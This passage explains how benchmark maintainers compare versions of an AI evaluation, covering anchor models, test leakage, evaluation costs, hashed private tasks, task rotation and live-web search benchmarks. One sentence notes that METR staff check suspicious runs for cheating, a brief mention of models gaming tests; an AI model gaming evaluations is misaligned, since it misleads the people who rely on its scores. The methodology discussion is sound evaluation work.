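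A maintainer who can use both methods can check one against the other, because they fail in different ways. Suppose current models score 10 points lower on the new questions than on the old anchor questions, but old models, which were trained before the anchor questions leaked, score only 4 points lower. The new questions may then be only about 4 points harder, with leakage accounting for the other 6 points. Astronomers detected the Earth's irregular rotation in a similar way, by comparing references that were unlikely to share the same error.

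### Costs, secrecy and the live internet

Overlap studies of agents can be expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running one model once through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and SWE-bench Multimodal cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Running the 31 anchors that Costa thought might be needed would cost $15,500 at $500 each and $68,200 at $2,200 each. A large company could easily afford this, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that testing costs already strain small academic groups.

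Careful freezing reduces the cost, because the maintainer doesn't need to run version 1 again if the old scores came from exactly the same conditions. If the harness is also unchanged, the maintainer needs to run the anchors only on the tasks that differ. In the invented example, that is 50 tasks out of 500, or about a tenth of the cost.

Staff time may be harder to save. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Because its tasks are private, METR also has to find a company that can run open-weight models correctly and will not keep the data.

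Private tasks also force outsiders to trust the maintainer. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that maintainers publish a hash of each task and its answer in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. When the maintainer retires and publishes the task, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered the task. This doesn't show that the task was any good, but once it is public, outsiders can look for mistakes themselves.

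Wohnig and colleagues would also replace a fixed share of the tasks in every round and never reuse published ones for scoring. That would suit an overlap study, because if a maintainer replaced a fifth of the tasks each time, consecutive versions would share the other four fifths. After five rounds, though, the first and last versions might have no tasks in common, and small errors in linking each version to the next could add up.

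Models that search the internet are the hardest to use as anchors, because even an unchanged model will find different pages next year, perhaps including the test's answers. Zhu and colleagues contrast BrowseComp, which uses the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every model the same fixed collection of documents. The fixed collection makes results repeatable but doesn't test how well a model copes with the live web. If the definition requires the live web, the maintainer can run every anchor on the old and new versions of the benchmark in the same week. The web will then be nearly the same for both, so the difference between their scores is still informative, even if neither set of scores is comparable with last year's.
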